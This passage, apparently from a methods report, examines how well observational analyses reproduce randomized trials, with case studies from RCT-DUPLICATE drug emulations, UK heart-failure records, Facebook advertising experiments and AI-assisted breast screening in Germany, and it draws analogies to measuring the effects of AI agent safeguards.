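RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested the method more strictly than the hormone and statin reanalyses did. Its researchers used one procedure to emulate 32 drug trials and counted how often the results agreed with those of the original trials. Wang and Schneeweiss reported the findings in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

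### Choosing and imitating the trials

The team chose only trials whose treatments, outcome and main eligibility criteria were recorded in insurance claims, rather than a random sample. It also had to be able to measure and balance the important confounders, and to find enough patients to match each trial's statistical power. Thirty of the trials had finished and two were still running.

The data came from three US databases, two commercial and one from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. The databases list diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs, with dates, but not causes of death, so the team counted all deaths where a trial had counted cardiovascular deaths.

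For each trial, the team wrote a protocol with the same parts as the one for hormones and registered it publicly before comparing outcomes between treatments. They then compared people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another, matching them on the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient would receive one drug rather than the other. The team estimated it from more than 100 recorded characteristics. Ten of the trials had a placebo group. Insurance records contain no placebo group, so the team instead used patients starting another drug that was not expected to affect the outcome.

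They fixed three measures of agreement in advance:

- **Significance:** both estimates and their confidence intervals are on the same side of "no effect". A pair could also agree partially if the database study met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, meaning that the drug was not unacceptably worse than its comparator.
- **Estimate:** the database estimate lies inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
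- **Standardized difference:** |z| < 1.96, where z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the trial and database estimates, usually logarithms of hazard ratios, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances.

### An agreement and a failure

The LEADER trial compared liraglutide, a diabetes drug, with placebo. The hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97). In the claims data, the unadjusted hazard ratio was 0.57, which would have suggested an implausibly large benefit, but after matching it was 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87). The matched result agrees with the trial on all three measures. Both intervals are below 1, and 0.82 lies inside the trial's interval. The logarithms of the two hazard ratios differ by 0.059, and the standard errors implied by the intervals are 0.056 and 0.034, so z = 0.059 / √(0.056² + 0.034²) = 0.90.

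IMPACT compared a three-drug inhaler with two-drug inhalers in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The three-drug inhaler reduced flare-ups in the trial (0.85, 0.80 to 0.90) but appeared to increase them in the claims data (1.13, 1.04 to 1.23). The z-score for the difference between the two results was −5.46. No other pair had statistically significant results in opposite directions.

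One explanation is that the two studies made different comparisons. Patients in the trial had to give up their regular inhalers at randomization, and 38% had been taking all three drugs, according to slides by the project's leaders in Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). Any of these patients assigned to two drugs lost one that may have been helping them. The project's leaders call this a "take-away-what-works" trial. The claims study instead compared people who were starting each treatment.

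The other explanation is confounding by indication, which happens when the reason for prescribing a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors tend to add a third drug when two are no longer enough, so the patients who start three are sicker. Matching moved the estimate from 1.22 to 1.13, toward the trial's result, and some of the remaining gap could be due to severity that the claims did not record. Wang and Schneeweiss say residual confounding, chance and differences in design are hard to separate.

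### The overall result

After seeing how the trials differed, the team divided them into those they had imitated closely and those they had not. They counted an imitation as close if it matched the comparator and outcome reasonably well and had none of four problems: treatment that began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs; a trial run-in that selected people who responded to one of the treatments; regular medication stopped at randomization; and a delayed effect.

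| | All 32 | 16 close imitations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (r) | 0.82 (0.64–0.91) | 0.93 (0.79–0.97) | 0.53 (0.00–0.83) |
| Significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardized difference | 75% | 88% | 69% |

People usually quote the correlation, but it would be perfect even if every database estimate were wrong by the same factor. It also moved to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86 when one or two possible outliers were dropped. The standardized difference is easier to interpret. If every pair had estimated the same effect without bias, about 95% would have passed that test, and 75% did.

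The mean difference between the paired estimates was 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, so there was almost no average error. But the limits for a single pair were −0.38 and 0.39, so someone relying on one database study could easily have a hazard ratio that is a third too low or almost half too high. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, also found little average difference from trials but large disagreement in individual cases.

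### What the agreement is evidence of

Supporters of the method argue that most of the failures occurred because researchers studied a different question from the one in the trial. The results of the close imitations fit this view, but the team defined "close" after seeing the results, so comparing them with the rest provides weaker evidence than it looks. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a different Wang, applied the same criteria to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close imitations.

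This is only partial confirmation, because 29 of the 106 pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. The review also tried to predict disagreement from design features, but its final model explained only about 10% of the variation. An analyst therefore can't use a checklist of design features to tell whether a new emulation would agree with a trial.

Some of the disagreement is due to chance, which affects trials as well as database studies. The two EINSTEIN trials tested the same blood thinner, one for clots in the lungs and one for clots in the legs. The lung trial had a hazard ratio of 1.12 (0.75 to 1.68), and the claims study that imitated it found 0.67, which is outside that range. But the leg trial had found 0.68 (0.44 to 1.04), almost the same as the claims estimate for the lung trial.

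Critics' main objections are that the trials were chosen because they were easy to imitate, that the analysts knew most of the results, and that the comparisons were nearly always between drugs.

Wang and Schneeweiss concede the first objection and describe their sample as highly selected. The review's lower correlation, from a wider range of data and treatments, suggests that selection did make the method look more accurate. Skeptics also score the same results more strictly. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, describe the 32 emulations as only 56% concordant, which is the share with full significance agreement.

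Registering the protocols limited how the analysts could use their knowledge of the answers, since they couldn't adjust a design after seeing its result. Predicting a trial that is still running is a better safeguard, and the project has done this for seven trials. Six had reported by April 2026, and in four the prediction and the trial result differed by no more than chance would explain. The most impressive prediction was for SOUL, a trial of oral semaglutide against placebo. The unadjusted claims estimate was 0.54, the estimate after matching was 0.85 (0.73 to 1.00), and the trial found 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96). PRONOUNCE was an easier test, because the trial stopped early and its interval was so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it.

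Two predictions did not match the trial results. For GRADE, a trial of diabetes drugs, the prediction from insurance claims was 1.01 and the trial result was 0.79. For COBRRA-VTE, a trial of blood thinners, the prediction was 0.67 and the result was 0.44, even though the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy lists the claims study as a close imitation of the trial.

Emulations outside the project are rarely tested this way. Wang and colleagues describe the emulations in their review as conducted after the trials had been published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered a protocol. Observational studies done before the trials can match them poorly. The review cites work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 such comparisons, in which the observational studies markedly overestimated the mortality benefit. Those studies did not set out to emulate a target trial, so timing errors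 may have contributed. Fan and colleagues cite an emulation, on treating heart attacks in older patients, that produced different findings from the trial that followed.

The objection about drug-to-drug comparisons is the most serious one for anyone who wants to know a safeguard's effect. When two patients have each just started a drug for the same condition, a doctor has judged that both need treatment, which rules out many hidden differences between them. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies* that comparing two similar vaccines is probably much less confounded than comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people.

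The project's figures support this. For RE-LY, another trial of a blood thinner, the trial's hazard ratio was 0.66 and the unadjusted claims estimate was 0.67. For RECORD1 both were 0.25, and matching moved the claims estimate to 0.17. These agreements show that the two groups were similar to begin with, so they are poor evidence that statistical adjustment works. LEADER and SOUL are better evidence, since their unadjusted estimates were far off. But both emulations used another drug in place of a placebo, and no emulation in the project compared people who started a drug with people who took nothing.

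A poor substitute for placebo produced false benefits when insurance claims were used to repeat three trials of diabetes drugs. The patients standing in for the placebo group took a much cheaper class of medicines, and the team expected residual confounding from income and social position, which are poorly recorded in claims. The trials found no effect, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, while the claims studies found 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, all with confidence intervals entirely below 1. Two of the three claims studies still counted as agreeing with the trials on every measure, though only partially on statistical significance, so the published agreement rates include some misleading results.

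A company could compare two safeguards for AI agents the way researchers compare two drugs. It is harder to learn how much harm one safeguard prevents, because the company has to compare sessions with and without that safeguard.

### Beta-blockers in UK primary care

Fan and colleagues tested the harder comparison. They used general practice records covering about 20% of the UK population, linked to hospital and death records, to study patients with a type of heart failure in which the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. Trials had already shown that beta-blockers reduce deaths in these patients and that digoxin does not change mortality, so the study used beta-blockers as a positive control (a comparison with a known effect) and digoxin as a negative control.

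As in the statin study, the team used a series of monthly trials, from January 2010 to January 2015. They excluded anyone who had taken the drug in the previous 12 months and followed everyone else for up to two years. The beta-blocker trials compared 8,076 starters with 409,254 non-starters.

The team tested whether better adjustment could remove confounding by indication. They matched on the propensity score, weighted by it, and used targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome and is consistent if either model is correct. All three methods used 39 recorded characteristics. The fourth method was a deep learning model that used each patient's full medical record up to the start of follow-up, so nobody had to choose the confounders in advance.

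The estimates for death within two years, as hazard or risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 (0.54–0.88) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) |
| Records, unadjusted | 1.13 (1.06–1.21) | 2.05 (1.92–2.20) |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 (0.93–1.13) | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 2.30 (2.04–2.60) |
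| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 (1.02–1.11) | 1.28 (1.25–1.30) |
| Deep learning | 1.16 (1.03–1.28) | 1.44 (1.30–1.59) |

Every method missed the benefit of beta-blockers and made digoxin look harmful. For both drugs, weighting gave a worse estimate than no adjustment.

To test whether the methods were at fault, the team ran a simulation. They kept the patients' real characteristics but generated treatments and deaths by formula, with five chronic conditions as confounders and a true ratio of 0.61. The unadjusted estimate was 1.20. With all five conditions available, the four methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When the team withheld two conditions, weighting gave 0.78 and targeted maximum likelihood gave 0.75. The deep learning estimate stayed at 0.64 because its input, the full record, still included both conditions.

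Deep learning can therefore make up for an analyst who forgets a confounder, but only if the confounder is somewhere in the record. The standard grading of heart failure symptoms was missing for more than 95% of patients, and heart rate for more than half. A doctor who prescribes digoxin has often seen how breathless the patient is, but the database may not include this in a form an analyst can use.

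Unmeasured confounding may not explain the whole failure. Among the non-starters in the digoxin trials, 73% were taking beta-blockers, so the patients eligible to start one were a minority whose doctors had not prescribed one in the past year. Beta-blockers may have helped these patients less than they helped the trial participants. The diagnostic codes also identified only about a tenth of people with heart failure. Differences between the patients are a weaker explanation for the digoxin result, because digoxin had no effect on mortality in its trial and would have to be considerably harmful in ordinary practice. Fan and colleagues accept that comparing two active treatments might have worked better.

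### Checks when there is no trial to compare with

Hubbard and colleagues recommend negative control outcomes, like the car accidents in the hormone example. The RCT-DUPLICATE team checked 35 control outcomes, some with an expected effect and some without, and 83% came out as expected. These checks did little to identify the bad emulations. The emulation of IMPACT was a bad one, but it passed, with no clear difference in pneumonia (1.09, 0.90 to 1.32). The emulation of TRITON-TIMI 38, a trial of drugs that prevent clotting, failed because one group had fewer hospital stays for pneumonia (0.83, 0.73 to 0.95), yet its main result agreed with the trial on all three measures. A negative control can only reveal confounding that it shares with the main outcome. If income affects heart attacks but not pneumonia, comparing pneumonia rates will not show that the groups differ in income.

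Benchmarking means testing the data and design first on a question that a trial has already answered, as researchers have also done with Facebook's advertising experiments. The leaders of RCT-DUPLICATE propose a procedure in three steps:

1. Emulate a finished trial and measure how far the database estimate diverges from the trial's. If the gap is too large, stop and look for the reason.
2. Use the same data and design for a related question with no trial.
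3. Recalculate the new estimate on the assumption that it diverges by a similar amount.

RECORD1, for example, tested a blood thinner after hip replacement. The trial's estimate was 0.25 and the claims study's was 0.17, which is 0.68 times as large. If the same design gave 0.30 for knee replacement, the corrected estimate would be 0.30 / 0.68 = 0.44. This is simplified, because the actual procedure treats the divergence between trial and claims study as uncertain and scales it to the precision of the studies. According to the slides, the assumption that the two divergences are alike can't be tested. It is plausible for hips and knees, but less so when the patients or the comparison drug also change.

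Another check is a sensitivity analysis for a hidden confounder, like the calculation for the invented safeguard data. The E-value condenses it into a single number. Suppose a hidden trait is a times as common among the treated as among the untreated and multiplies the risk of the outcome by b. The largest risk ratio it can create when the treatment has no effect is ab / (a + b − 1). The E-value is the strength the trait would need if a and b were equal. Setting E² / (2E − 1) equal to the observed risk ratio RR and solving gives:

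E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For digoxin, targeted maximum likelihood gave a risk ratio of 1.28, so E = 1.28 + √(1.28 × 0.28) = 1.88. A trait that was 1.88 times as common among people starting digoxin, and that multiplied their risk of death by 1.88, could have produced the whole result. The value 1.88 is a minimum because it assumes that every starter has the trait and 53% of non-starters do, which gives a bias of 1.88 / (1 + 0.53 × 0.88) = 1.28. A rarer trait with the same ratios would produce less bias.

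The E-value does not show whether such a trait exists. Irregular heartbeat, which the team recorded and adjusted for, was 2.5 times as common among digoxin starters (86.9% versus 34.4%), so large differences between the groups are realistic here. The E-value also covers only confounding, so a study that badly miscounts time can still have a large, reassuring E-value.

The E-value can also mislead in the other direction, because it measures only how strong confounding would have to be to explain an effect away. The beta-blocker estimate of 1.06 has an E-value of 1.31, which an analyst might take to mean that there is hardly any effect to explain. If the trials' 0.69 was also right for these patients, bias had multiplied the risk ratio by about 1.5 and hidden a 31% reduction in risk. A confounder would have needed strengths of about 2.4 to do that.

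Some problems should stop the analysis before it reaches these checks. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, list several, including records that systematically omit key confounders, kinds of patients who never receive one of the treatments, and treatments with no meaningful time zero. They write that in such cases the right conclusion may be that the data cannot support a causal estimate credible enough for the decision.

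## Advertising experiments at Facebook

The general practice records in the heart failure study did not show how breathless a patient was. A company that logs nearly everything its users do might have no such gaps. Facebook is a good place to test this because it runs randomized advertising experiments on users whose behavior it also records in detail.

Advertising logs resemble agent telemetry. They cover millions of users, with a long history for each, and an algorithm that predicts the outcome helps decide who gets the treatment. Facebook's algorithm predicts who will buy, and an agent's safeguard may act on a prediction of which actions are dangerous, although users also choose some safeguards themselves. The bias could run in opposite directions, though. Advertising looks more effective than it is if likely buyers see the ads, while a safeguard that activates mainly during dangerous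 sessions would look useless or harmful.

### Who sees an ad

When a user opens Facebook, advertisers compete for each ad space in an auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, explain why people who see an ad differ from those who don't. Those who see it spend more time online, where they also shop. During a campaign, the system identifies which users tend to buy and bids more for them. Competing bids also affect who sees the ad. For example, if another company bids heavily for mothers, fewer mothers see the first company's ad.

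In an experiment, Facebook randomly divides the target audience into a test group and a control group. The ad enters auctions for both groups, but when it wins a space on a control user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead. Control users therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign.

One retailer's campaign, with 25.5 million users, shows how the researchers calculated the effect. They multiplied all purchase rates by a secret constant, which does not change the ratios. The purchase rate was 0.045% in the test group and 0.033% in the control group, so the intention-to-treat effect was 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, and it could not affect the others, so the effect on those who saw it was 0.012 / 0.37, or about 0.033 points. These users bought at a rate of 0.079% and would have bought at 0.046% without the ad. The lift, as advertisers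 call this percentage increase, was 73% (95% confidence interval 49 to 103).

### Fifteen campaigns

Gordon and colleagues did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015, each with 2 million to 140 million users. They then ignored the control groups and compared exposed with unexposed users inside the test groups, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. This comparison is cleaner than the drug emulations allowed, because the experimental and observational estimates concern the same users, weeks and outcome. A gap between them therefore can't be explained by a difference in the question.

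The team tried exact matching on age and gender, matching and stratification on the propensity score, regression, and combinations of these. They added variables in four steps: Facebook profile data, census data for the user's zip code, recent activity on each type of device, and a score, based on thousands of behaviors, for how similar the user was to people the advertiser wanted to reach. The table gives the percentage lift in purchases for four campaigns. The last column gives the range across five methods that used all the variables.

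| Campaign | Randomized trial | Exposed vs. unexposed | Matched on age and gender | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (16 to 46) | 117 | 116 | 49 to 94 |
| 4 | 73 (49 to 103) | 216 | 222 | 37 to 100 |
| 9 | 2.4 (−0.1 to 5) | 3,974 | 3,414 | 1,306 to 1,724 |
| 15 | 2.4 (0.4 to 5) | 26 | 26 | −14 to −12 |

The figures in the third column are 100 percentage points higher in the paper, apparently because it reports the ratio of the two purchase rates instead of the percentage increase. After correcting for this, matching on age and gender barely changed the estimates in three of the four campaigns.

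For the retailer's campaign, campaign 4, stratification combined with regression gave an estimate of 74%, almost exactly the right answer. The same method gave 1,656% in campaign 9, where the 6.6% of the test group who saw the ad bought about 40 times as often as the rest. In campaign 15, adjustment overcorrected, making a slightly useful campaign look harmful. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Most errors were overestimates, and no method was reliably the best.

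The methods did better for registrations and page views. Gordon and colleagues think this is because people seldom find a campaign's registration page without an ad, which means few registrations or page views would have happened anyway and been mistaken for the ad's effect.

An advertiser with only the logs could not have told campaign 4 from campaign 9. The usual diagnostic is balance, meaning that exposed and unexposed users have similar averages on every recorded variable after matching. Gordon and colleagues achieved good balance in all the campaigns, including those with very large errors. They then simulated a hidden confounder to find how strong it would have to be to account for the remaining bias. In campaign 4, a confounder that explained as little as the census data would have been enough, while in campaign 9 it would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all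 the recorded variables combined.

### More experiments, more variables and a better method

Dated methods and too few variables may explain these errors. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested that explanation in *Close Enough?*, using 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020 with about 7.9 billion user-experiment observations. Many of the experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The researchers had more than 5,000 variables, including users' interests, their earlier purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's prediction, at the first auction, of whether showing the ad would lead to a purchase.

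They used double machine learning, which combines a model of exposure with a model of the outcome. Both were deep learning models. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the users into three parts. On two of them, train one model to predict who sees the ad, e(X), and another to predict who would buy without seeing it, g(X), where X stands for the recorded variables.
2. In the third part, subtract each exposed user's predicted outcome from the actual outcome Y and average the differences.
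3. Correct this average for mistakes in g. The unexposed users reveal those mistakes, because they really did not see the ad. Weight their prediction errors by e(X) / (1 − e(X)), so that they resemble the exposed users, and subtract the result.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the three estimates.

In symbols, with N₁ exposed users, the estimate in each part is:

(1/N₁) × [Σ exposed (Y − g(X)) − Σ unexposed (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) × (Y − g(X))]

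Flexible models tend to fit quirks of the users they are trained on, and predicting for different users removes the bias this would cause. The correction in step 3 also makes the estimate less sensitive to small errors in either model. Like ordinary matching, the method still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

| Median across experiments | Page views and similar | Adding to cart and similar | Purchases and similar |
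|---|---|---|---|
| Lift in the trial | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Lift by propensity score stratification | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Lift by double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Absolute error of double machine learning | 115 points | 103 points | 57 points |

Double machine learning did better than stratification on most measures, but its estimates were still far from the trials' estimates. In 75% of comparisons, the difference was larger than chance would explain. In roughly a fifth, double machine learning was further from the trial's estimate than a plain comparison of exposed and unexposed users.

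The errors were smaller when a campaign sought new customers rather than people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, when few people would have bought without the ad, and when a smaller share of the test group saw it. The last finding does not fit well with the earlier paper's tentative explanation that campaign 9's huge error came from its low exposure rate. Even in favorable conditions, the average error was too large for the estimates to be much use.

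### What the logs left out

The researchers call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". To model who sees an ad, an analyst would need to know what determined whether it entered each auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. Facebook does not normally keep this information. Storing it for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive, and the researchers doubt that anyone could make a business case for it when experiments are cheaper. They cite one encouraging exception, a 2021 study in which Tunuguntla built his own bidding system, kept the data on each bid request, and recovered the result of a randomized trial.

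Timing may also have contributed. The researchers recorded most variables on the Sunday before a campaign began, then grouped users by whether they saw the ad at any point during it. A user who started looking for a sofa on Wednesday could be shown sofa ads on Thursday as a result, but Sunday's data would not include that search. Neither paper set out to emulate a target trial. A closer emulation would start follow-up at each auction and use the information available at that moment, much as the statin researchers started a new trial every month. Facebook did not keep the auction records needed for this design.

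Keeping every record could cause positivity to fail. If an algorithm chose who saw an ad by a fixed rule, and the analyst had all its inputs, every user's probability of exposure given those inputs would be zero or one. Facebook's system leaves some exposure to chance, since an advertiser may have spent the day's budget before a particular user logs on. A safeguard that always blocks actions above a certain risk score would leave no unblocked actions above that score for comparison.

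### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Large logs make confounded estimates look trustworthy. Suppose an ad has no effect, but the people who see it are likelier buyers, so that 1.2% of them buy and 1.0% of the others do. The apparent effect is 0.2 percentage points, all of it bias. With n users in each group, the standard error is √((0.012 × 0.988 + 0.010 × 0.990) / n), which gives these intervals:

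| Users in each group | Expected estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | −0.09 to 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.2 points | 0.197 to 0.203 |

The true effect, zero, lies inside the first interval and outside the other two. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Adding users reduces the variance toward zero but leaves the bias unchanged, so an analyst with 10,000 users is more likely than one with more users to conclude correctly that there is no clear evidence of an effect.

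A large sample does help indirectly, because it lets the analyst fit a richer model of the recorded variables. Errors in the 663 experiments were generally smaller when the test group was larger.

### A case where adjustment nearly worked

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) also used Facebook data and reached a much more hopeful result. They measured how much more likely people are to share a web page after seeing a friend share it. For a small, random selection of users and pages, Facebook hid the friend's post. Users shared the page 0.130% of the time when they saw the post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

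Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomized control group with 677 million observations of users who had not seen such a post for ordinary reasons. They stratified on propensity scores, adding different variables in turn:

| Adjustment | Relative risk of sharing (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 (24.1–33.0) |
| Demographics and general Facebook activity | 20.0 (17.8–22.3) |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 (10.4–12.8) |
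| Demographics, activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 (7.8–9.7) |
| All of these | 7.4 (6.7–8.2) |
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 (6.5–7.0) |

Adjusting for one closely related variable, how often the user had shared pages from the same website in the previous six months, removed more bias than adjusting for thousands of less relevant ones. Adjusting for that variable along with demographics and general activity removed 91% of the bias. Adjusting for all the variables removed 97% and gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

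The advertising researchers also had data on past outcomes, in the form of earlier purchases from the advertiser, but the data covered at most a month, and people may buy from a given shop only rarely. How users came to be exposed probably matters as well. Users see a link because a friend shared it, and friends tend to like the same things. A taste for a particular newspaper lasts for months, so six months of sharing is a good measure of it. By contrast, an ad auction responds to a prediction that Facebook keeps updating, and the wish to buy a sofa may come and go within a week.

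The peer effect was also so large that a modest error hardly mattered. The best estimate, 7.4, is about 10% above the experimental one. For an ad with a true lift of 5%, the same proportional error would give an estimated lift of about 15% (1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155), three times the true lift. The size of the effects therefore explains part of the contrast between the two sets of results.

Adjustment did not work for websites that few users had shared from before the study. All the observational estimates for these websites remained badly biased, because hardly anyone had a relevant history. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against relying on such adjustment for new or rare behavior. Destructive agent actions may be one example. The natural counterpart of past sharing would be a user's earlier incidents, but most users may have had none.

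### Predicting effects from past experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) later proposed using experiments on some advertising campaigns to estimate the effects of others, in *Predictive Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*. Their method treats each campaign as one observation. A model is trained on campaigns with trials to predict a campaign's true effect from its measured features, and is then applied to campaigns without trials. The features can include events after exposure, such as clicks, which are useful for prediction even though they would be invalid as controls for confounding.

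*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, a 2026 version of this work, tested the method on 2,226 Meta experiments. The method explained 88% of the variation in extra purchases or other conversions per dollar among campaigns not used to fit the model. The industry's standard measure, which credits a sale to the last ad the customer clicked within seven days, explained 19%. The practical gain was smaller, since decisions based on the method disagreed with decisions based on the trials in 8 to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20% for the standard measure.

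The approach resembles benchmarking drug studies against finished trials, with thousands of trials to learn from. A company could try it with safeguards if it had run experiments on enough of them, perhaps those it could remove without much damage. It would then have to assume that the pattern also holds for the safeguards it cannot withhold, which likely prevent the worst harm.

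## AI-supported breast screening in Germany

Some German breast screening sites use an AI system as a safeguard, to warn radiologists when they are about to pass a suspicious image as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) estimated the system's effect without randomization. The study, called PRAIM, used the records of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its logs contained the main reason a case ended up in one group or the other, which was an advantage over the Facebook studies. A Swedish randomized trial has since addressed a similar question.

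In the German program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The 12 sites also had a viewer made by the Berlin company Vara, with two AI features. One put a "normal" tag on the examinations that looked least suspicious, about 57% of the total. The other, called the safety net, picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. The viewer showed a warning and marked the suspicious region only after the radiologist had judged one of these examinations unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning.

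Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use this viewer or their usual software, much as Claude Code users choose a permission mode. The AI scored every examination, whichever they used. Vara, one of the institutions behind the paper, collected the data through its routine quality monitoring.

### PRAIM as a target trial

| Part of the protocol | The trial | The imitation in PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
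| Eligibility | Women aged 50–69 attending screening | The same, minus 1,276 women with missing outcomes or cancellations |
| Strategies | Double reading with the AI viewer, or without it | At least one reader submitted the report in the AI viewer, or neither did |
| Assignment | Random | By the radiologists' choice |
| Time zero | When the images are ready, before anyone sees a tag | The same images, but the group is fixed only when the readers submit their reports |
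| Outcomes | Recall and confirmed breast cancer, then cancers that screening missed | Recall and confirmed breast cancer, with at least 200 days of follow-up |
| Analysis | Comparison of the groups as randomized | Comparison after overlap weighting |

The strategies row covers a mixture of treatments. Only one of the two readers used the AI viewer in 59% of the AI group, and Vara updated the software ten times during the study.

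Assigning the groups late lets the assignment depend on what the radiologists see. If a radiologist notices a lump in the AI viewer and moves to the other software to annotate it, and the second reader also uses that software, the cancer counts for the control group. Late assignment does not create immortal time here, since a cancer is either on the image or not when the radiologists look at it.

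### How the radiologists' choice biased the comparison

Radiologists could see the normal tags in the worklist before they opened an examination. During the study, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. These radiologists switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers had annotated in the same program, and because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once.

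As a result, 59.4% of the AI group's examinations had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers in the study were in normal-tagged examinations, so the control group had more cancers to find. The radiologists were another source of confounding, because some were better at finding cancer, some recalled more women, and some rarely used the AI viewer.

Eisemann and colleagues had not anticipated the switching and had to change their analysis plan. They simulated data with this bias and tried several corrections. Only overlap weighting gave unbiased estimates with enough statistical power. They applied it using two variables, the normal tag and the "reader set" (the radiologists who read the examination).

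Like inverse probability weighting, the method starts from the propensity score e, here the probability that a given reader set would use the AI viewer for an examination with a given tag. It then weights each examination by the probability of the treatment it did not get:

- examinations in the AI group count 1 − e
- examinations in the control group count e

If one pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 98 of 100 similar examinations, inverse probability weighting counts each of the other two 50 times, so a single cancer among them could distort the result. With overlap weights, each of the 98 counts as 0.02 and each of the other two as 0.98, so both groups total 1.96. A pair that splits 100 examinations evenly contributes 25 to each group and so has far more influence. *Addressing Extreme Propensity Scores via the Overlap Weights* (2019) recommends the method for data like these because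 the usual remedy, discarding extreme cases, depends on an arbitrary cutoff. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) introduced these weights and showed that they give the most precise estimate in a broad class of weighting schemes.

Only 325 of the 547 reader sets appear in both groups, and the others have almost no influence on the result. The estimate therefore applies to radiologists who used both kinds of software, and might not hold for those who always avoided the AI.

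### Detection and recall

The table shows rates per 1,000 women. The "tag only" rows are standardized like the invented safeguard data, using the counts that Eisemann and colleagues published.

| | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for tag only | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, overlap weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
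| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for tag only | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
| Recalls, overlap weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |

Adjusting the cancer results for the tag makes the AI look better, as expected if the switching explanation is right, because the AI group had the easier examinations.

The recall results are more surprising, because adjusting for the tag alone widens the gap and only the full weighting removes it. This is probably because radiologists who recall many women also used the AI viewer more. The finding that the AI did not increase recalls therefore depends heavily on comparing each reader set with itself. That comparison seems reasonable, and the results for cancer and recall changed little when the team adjusted for individual readers instead of reader sets.

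Some confounding may remain. The tag only separates normal examinations from the rest, which range from slightly unclear to obviously suspicious. Of the untagged examinations, the AI classified 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The main analysis did not adjust for this difference, although the data include these classifications.

Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which the estimated effect should be zero. They estimated 0.8% (−9.9 to 11.6) and concluded that there was no residual confounding. The interval is too wide for that conclusion, since it allows a bias of about 10% in either direction.

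### What the warnings caught and what they changed

The safety net's own record in the AI group looks impressive:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Warning shown, because a reader had judged the images unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

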